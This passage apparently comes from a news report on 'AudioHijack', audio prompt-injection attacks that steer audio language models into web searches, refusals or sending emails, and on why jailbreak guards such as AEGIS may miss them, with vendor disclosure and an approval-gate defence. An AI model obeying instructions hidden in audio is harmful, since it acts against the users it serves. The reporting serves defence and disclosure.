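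*AEGIS* (2026) presents a guard that uses a model's internal signals, as the attention detector does, and tests it on jailbreaks of six models. Success against jailbreaks would not show that such a guard stops AudioHijack, because jailbreaks are attempts to get harmful output, while an AudioHijack clip may contain only music and lead to an ordinary-looking web search or refusal. A guard that looks for harmful content could find none in the clip or the answer.

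Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Microsoft said the researchers had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers can build further protection into their applications, but named no specific fix for AudioHijack. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from IEEE Spectrum. Liu and colleagues reported their attacks to the teams behind the Doubao assistant and the Qwen models, and do not claim that either team has fixed the problem.

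Voxtral-Mini's own requests for confirmation stopped some of the emails, but an attacker who controls the model's answer may be able to make the model skip this step. A developer could avoid relying on the model by adding separate software that holds every outgoing email until the user approves it. None of these studies measured how many attacks such software would stop, or how often users would approve a malicious request out of habit.
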